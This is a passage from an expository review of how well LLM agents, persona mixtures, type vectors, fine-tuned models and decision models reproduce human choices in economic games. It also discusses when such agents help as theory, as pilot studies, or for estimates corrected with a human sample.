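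It isn't clear how much it matters whether a model plays a person or predicts what that person would do. In Ma's dictator games, agents gave similar answers either way, but that study used older models and a famous game. Vivalt's papers cover a broad range of economic interventions, such as bans on phones in schools, but the forecasting models didn't also act as subjects. Running the same model in both roles on a new experiment would show whether the knowledge behind its forecasts also guides its choices. Newly invented games are well suited to this because they have no published results.

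## Fitting agents to human data, and what fitted agents can be used for

Default agents on one model mostly agree with one another, unlike people. One way to reproduce human disagreement is a calibrated mixture, a population of agents with different personas in proportions fitted to human choices. Horton and colleagues built one from the three personas they had tried on Charness and Rabin's dictator games. One persona cares only about the total payoff, another only about fairness, and the third only about its own payoff.

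### Mixing three personas

The method starts with the share of each persona's agents that choose the first option in each of the six games. A program then looks for the three weights that make this sum, taken over the games, as small as possible:

sum of (*w*ₜ × *p*ₜ + *w*ᶠ × *p*ᶠ + *w*ˢ × *p*ˢ − *h*)²

Here *h* is the share of people who chose the first option, and each *p* is the share of agents with a given persona who chose it (t for total, f for fair, s for selfish). The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so they always describe a possible population. For GPT-4o, the best weights were 0.37 for the total-payoff persona, 0.10 for the fair one and 0.53 for the selfish one.

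In Barc2, the fair and selfish agents choose the first option and the total-payoff agents choose the second, so the mixture predicts that 10% + 53% = 63% will choose the first option. In the human data, 52% of people chose it. The table shows the same calculation for two other games, assuming that every agent follows its persona.

| Game | Personas choosing the first option | Mixture | People |
|---|---|---|---|
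| Barc2 | fair, selfish | 63% | 52% |
| Barc8 | selfish | 53% | 67% |
| Berk23 | total, selfish | 90% | 100% |

For the other three models, the fitted weight on the fair persona was zero, but this doesn't mean that people don't care about fairness. In Barc2 the fair persona makes the same choice as the selfish one, and in Barc8 it makes the same choice as the total-payoff one, so the fit can often match the human choices without it. In Berk23 the fair persona makes a choice that no human subject made.

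A fit to six games gives little evidence about how agents will play other games, so Horton and colleagues tested the same weights on Charness and Rabin's two-stage games, where player A can let player B decide. For each model, they drew 100 agents at random according to the weights and had each play every game five times in both roles. The mean squared error between the share of agents and the share of people choosing the option labelled "Left" was 0.182 for default agents and 0.094 for the mixtures.

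If these figures are plain averages over games, roles and models, the typical gap is their square root, about 43 percentage points for default agents and 31 for the mixtures. The mixtures are a clear improvement, but 31 points is still a very large error for a share that runs from 0 to 100%.

The fitted mixture of personas may not even beat the trivial rule of predicting a 50–50 split for every decision. That rule has a mean squared error of about 0.079 across the 20 two-person games of this kind in Charness and Rabin's study. The comparison is exact only if Horton and colleagues used all 20 games, but it suggests that much of the gain comes from avoiding the default agents' extreme predictions, since any mixture of personas that disagree will pull predictions towards the middle.

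### 883,320 invented games

Manning and Horton apply the same idea on a much larger scale in *General Social Agents*. They began with the 11–20 money request game and ten prompts, most of which told GPT-4o how many steps ahead to think. They fitted the prompts' weights to the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 players. Nearly half the weight went to a prompt describing someone who varies between thinking one, two and three steps ahead.

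They also fitted prompts unrelated to strategy. Among 20 historical figures, 89% of the weight went to Julius Caesar, and the fit was hardly better than the default agent's. Ten agents that each always picked one fixed number could match the human data perfectly, but they kept picking the same numbers when the payoffs changed and people's choices shifted, so a good fit to one game is weak evidence. The strategic agents, however, came much closer than default agents to people's choices in two variants of the game that were not used in the fitting.

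Manning and Horton then defined a family of 883,320 games. In each one, two players pick a number from a range and earn points that depend on it, plus a bonus under one of eleven rules. For example, the bonus might go to players whose numbers match, or to a player whose number is lower than the other's by a set amount. They drew 1,500 of these games at random and recruited 4,500 people, of whom they could use 4,249, about three per game. The agents kept the weights from the 11–20 game.

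The test compared how much probability each method had given to the choices people made. On average (a geometric mean), the fitted agents gave those choices 1.54 times as much probability as default agents did and 1.38 times as much as an equilibrium did. Many of the games have several equilibria, and one game has more than 10,000, so Manning and Horton used a standard rule to select one for each game. The fitted agents also gave people's choices 1.48 times as much probability as a cognitive hierarchy model did. In that model, some players choose at random and each higher level responds to a mixture of the levels below it. Manning and Horton had preregistered the comparisons with default agents and the equilibrium, but they added the cognitive hierarchy model later, after readers suggested it.

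These margins look less impressive given that the fitted agents gave people's choices only 1.22 times as much probability as equal guessing, which treats every option as equally likely. Since 1.22 is smaller than the other three ratios, equal guessing must have done better than the default agents, the equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model. In a game with ten options, equal guessing gives each one 10%, and an advantage of 1.22 raises the probability of the option a person chose to about 12%.

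The measure heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions, even though Manning and Horton made the agents' and the equilibrium's predictions less extreme by mixing in 20% random play. The fitted agents look better on a simpler measure. About 24% of people chose the option that the agents rated most likely, compared with the roughly 9% expected from guessing at random.

Because the researchers drew the games at random, the average result should hold for the whole family, including games that nobody has played. This is a stronger guarantee than most agent studies offer, but it applies only to this family. All of its games are single-round number games for two players, and none of them directly tests generosity.

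The paper's evidence on fairness comes from a smaller study in its appendix. Instead of assigning GPT-4o pure types, Manning and Horton gave it ratings from 1 to 10 for its concern for the total, for itself and for equality. They searched for the three sets of ratings that together best matched the six dictator games. In the two-stage games, the average error was 17 points for player A's decisions and 15 for player B's, compared with 52 and 29 for default agents. Predicting 50–50 every time would give errors of 21 and 27, so the fitted agents beat that trivial rule, more clearly for player B.

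The fitted agents' advantage was smaller in eight new three-player allocation games, which 494 people played. Their average error was 20.6 points, about 21% lower than the default agents' 25.9. People's choices were split fairly evenly in most of these games, so predicting a 50–50 split might have done just as well.

### Personas built from measured traits

Horton and colleagues invented their personas and then fitted the proportion of each. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) instead took 1,000 personas from real people. Each agent received one American's age, gender and scores on 21 measures, including altruism, trust, risk aversion and willingness to punish, from an earlier survey with real payments. A shorter version of the persona contained only six of the measures.

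The agents, run on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played a single-round ultimatum game over 100 coins. Without personas, responders on all three models accepted almost any offer above 20 coins. With personas, acceptance rose gradually with the offer, as it does among people. With the better of the two persona versions for each model, the Wasserstein distance from the human responders fell by 58% to 69%. For proposers, it fell by only 14% to 33%.

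Kitadai and colleagues suggest that a responder's decision depends on traits the survey measured directly, such as dislike of inequality, whereas a proposer also has to anticipate someone else's reaction. The Karlsruhe experiment with "dark" personalities found the reverse, with proposers following their personas while responders often did not. The kind of persona seems to matter as much as the role. Kitadai and colleagues also took the traits and the human game results from different groups of people, so they could check whether the agents matched humans as a group but not whether each agent chose like the person it represented.

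Much shorter personas can also reproduce a varied population. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) described each agent only by a type vector, which is a list of trait ratings such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5". Five traits with five levels each give 5⁵ = 3,125 possible vectors. The researchers ran these agents on GPT-4.1 in ten roles from classic games and compared their decisions with 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people, mostly students in classrooms.

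Default agents' choices were concentrated on one or two options in most roles. Mixtures of type vectors came close to the human distributions in most roles, and risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were nearly enough to achieve this. Neither altruism nor fairness was among these three traits, although the games include the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games.

Altruism and fairness may still matter in those games. Jackson and colleagues fitted separate weights for each role, so a trait helps the fit if changing its level spreads out the agents' choices, whatever the trait is called. When they matched agents to individual people, even agents given a meaningless trait, such as how much milk they take in their coffee, did better than the default agent. Economic traits did better once the researchers combined two or more. Like Horton and colleagues, Jackson and colleagues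 don't treat a good fit as proof of people's motives.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

Another fix is to train the model itself on human choices. The best-known example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned a version of Llama on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, it predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than existing psychological models did. But it was also one of the models whose answers diverged from people's when Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of a question with a small edit. Horton and colleagues also object that fine-tuning can make a model lose some of what it learned earlier, and that it doesn't show which theory accounts for the improvement, whereas a fitted set of personas might.

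Decision models, a newer alternative, read a situation, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option instead of a written answer. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten decision models with eight language models, using a household spending survey, a field experiment with job applicants and five games (dictator, ultimatum, trust, public goods and bomb).

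In the games, the four strongest decision models came closer to the human distribution than the language models did in 79 of 80 comparisons. The language models were better at matching the most common human choice, as measured by Mei and colleagues' Turing test, which doesn't reward variety. In the field experiment, applicants chose between a standard job and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap changed, the decision models' choices shifted gradually, like people's, while the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other.

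The strongest decision models were also about ten times faster than the fastest language model and could be over a hundred times cheaper, which matters for a simulated economy with millions of players. But in the games they could only choose among ten ranges of numbers, such as 0 to 9, so a dictator who gives nothing looks the same as one who gives 9%. That difference is important to any theory of altruism, and about a third of human dictators give nothing.

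Matching the distribution in each game separately also ignores how one person's choices are correlated across games and rounds. Someone who gives nothing as a dictator may well contribute little to a public good. A program that draws a new choice from the right distribution in every game or round would not reproduce that correlation unless the prompt also described the player.

### Predicting a particular person

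Some researchers want agents that stand in for specific individuals. Jackson and colleagues looked for a single type vector to fit all of each person's choices, using 1,734 people who had played at least five of the ten roles. The default agent's choices differed from a typical person's by 29% of the available range. With one well-chosen trait, the difference fell to 13%. For 448 people, about a quarter, no type vector came within 10%.

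These people made only about five decisions each, and with thousands of type vectors to choose from, some will fit five decisions by luck. Jackson and colleagues therefore left out one game at a time, found each person's best type from the other games, and predicted the choice in the missing one. They expressed the error relative to that of a machine-learning program trained on how other people had played the missing game. The relative error was 1.11 for the type vectors, 1.43 for a randomly chosen person's choice and 1.73 for a uniform random guess. Jackson and colleagues had picked the number of traits that worked best for each game, so the 1.11 somewhat overstates how well the type vectors predict.

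A random person's choice is also an easy baseline to beat. If choices followed a bell curve, predicting the median human choice for everyone would have about 29% less error than a random draw, for a score of roughly 1.01. The human distributions are more irregular, so this figure is only a guide. The comparison suggests that the type vectors predict about as well as someone who knows what people typically do in the missing game. This is useful when nobody has played the game yet, but it is weak evidence that the agents capture how individual players differ.

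Longer descriptions of people have had mixed results. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The resulting agents matched the participants' answers to a large social survey 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. In economic games, the correlation between agents and people was lower, at 0.66, after a similar adjustment for people's own inconsistency. An interview about someone's life may contain more about their opinions than about how they would play these games.

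Researchers usually build digital twins from questionnaires rather than interviews. One dataset for building them covers 2,058 Americans, who each spent almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions, including repeats of classic economic experiments. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2026), Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran new studies and found that the average correlation between twins' answers and those of the people they represent was only about 0.2.

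### Theory, pilot study or evidence

How good an agent has to be depends on what it is used for. Horton and colleagues argue that agent experiments are closer to economic theory than to empirical research, though they look like the latter. Their example is an economist who wonders why large firms pay more than small ones for similar workers. She would normally try out different sets of assumptions, but she could also simulate a job seeker with offers from a start-up and a large company. If the agent accepts a lower starting wage at the large company because it expects faster raises there, she has a mechanism to look for in real wage data. Like any untested theory, the simulation may be wrong.

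Horton and colleagues also recommend agents for pilot studies, where researchers can check the wording of a question, explore many versions of a design and estimate how many people they need. They point out that social scientists themselves are poor at forecasting experimental results, so an agent doesn't have to be very accurate to help. I find this convincing for spotting confusing instructions and choosing which designs to try, but much less so for estimating sample sizes, because agents often exaggerate effects.

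Gao and colleagues are more cautious because, in their experiments with the 11–20 game, it was hard to predict how a model would fail. Bin Tareaf assigns evidence grades to the results in SILICA, and almost all of them qualify for exploratory claims. That standard is modest, since none of SILICA's models came close to the human contribution in the last round of the public goods game.

All of these researchers would want human data before drawing firm conclusions about people, but they differ on how much success in one game should raise confidence in the next. Horton and colleagues advise testing agents on related games with known human results, and trusting them more where the theory translates into clear instructions and the subject is common in online text. Manning and Horton's results support this for closely similar games. But Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 points when Bin Tareaf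 swapped the order of two options, which is a reason for doubt because the two prompts were nearly identical.

A researcher can steer agents towards a desired answer by adjusting the prompt. Fitting gives the researcher more ways to do this, because they also choose the candidate personas, the human data and the measure of distance. To guard against this, Horton and colleagues recommend varying the prompt and publishing the code. Manning and Horton preregistered their agents before any human subject played, which is a stronger safeguard because nobody could then adjust the agents to fit the results.

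Even an honest experiment can change more than the researcher intends. Horton and colleagues had agents built on 43 models hire a dishwasher with and without a $15 hourly minimum wage. The minimum raised the hired worker's wage by $1.31 when the prompt didn't mention the usual pay for the job, and by $1.98 when it gave the usual pay as $12. Without that figure, the agents may have guessed the usual pay from the applicants' requests, which the minimum wage had pushed up. Human subjects might do the same, so Horton and colleagues see this as a general problem of applying experiments to the outside world. In altruism and fairness games, an agent might similarly infer the other player's identity or wealth from the size of the stakes.

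### Correcting agents with a small human sample

A researcher who needs an actual estimate can collect some human data and use it to correct the agents. Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan set out the conditions for this in *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework*. One version, prediction-powered inference, uses a simple formula:

estimate = average agent prediction for everyone + average of (human choice − agent prediction) in the human sample

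Suppose a researcher has profiles of 2,000 people and wants to know how much they would give in a dictator game. Agents built from the profiles give 45% on average. The researcher picks 200 of the 2,000 people at random and has them play. These 200 give 27% on average, while their agents gave 44%. The agents are therefore 17 points too generous, and the corrected estimate for all 2,000 people is 45 − 17 = 28%.

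The correction works however biased the agents are, as long as the 200 people are a random sample of the 2,000. It would not work if the researcher corrected the agents with students and applied the result to pensioners. The agents' quality affects only the precision. If the researcher has far more predictions than human players and gives the predictions the best possible weight, the human sample is worth

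*n* / (1 − *r*²)

people, where *n* is its actual size and *r* is the correlation between the agents' and the people's choices. With *r* = 0.7, 200 people are worth about 392. With *r* = 0.2, the average for digital twins, they are worth about 208, which would hardly repay the trouble of building the agents. Default agents that all give half add nothing, because their predictions don't distinguish one person from another. For this purpose, an agent that is far too generous but ranks people correctly is much more useful than one that gets the average right.

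*Agentic Economic Modeling* (2026) tested a related correction on a field experiment that covered many regions. With human data from only 10% of the regions, the corrected model estimated an effect of −65 ± 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), compared with −60 ± 8 in the full human experiment. With human data from only the first day, the correction narrowed the 95% confidence interval from 52 basis points to 4. That interval is trustworthy only if people behaved the same way on later days, which can't be determined from the agents.
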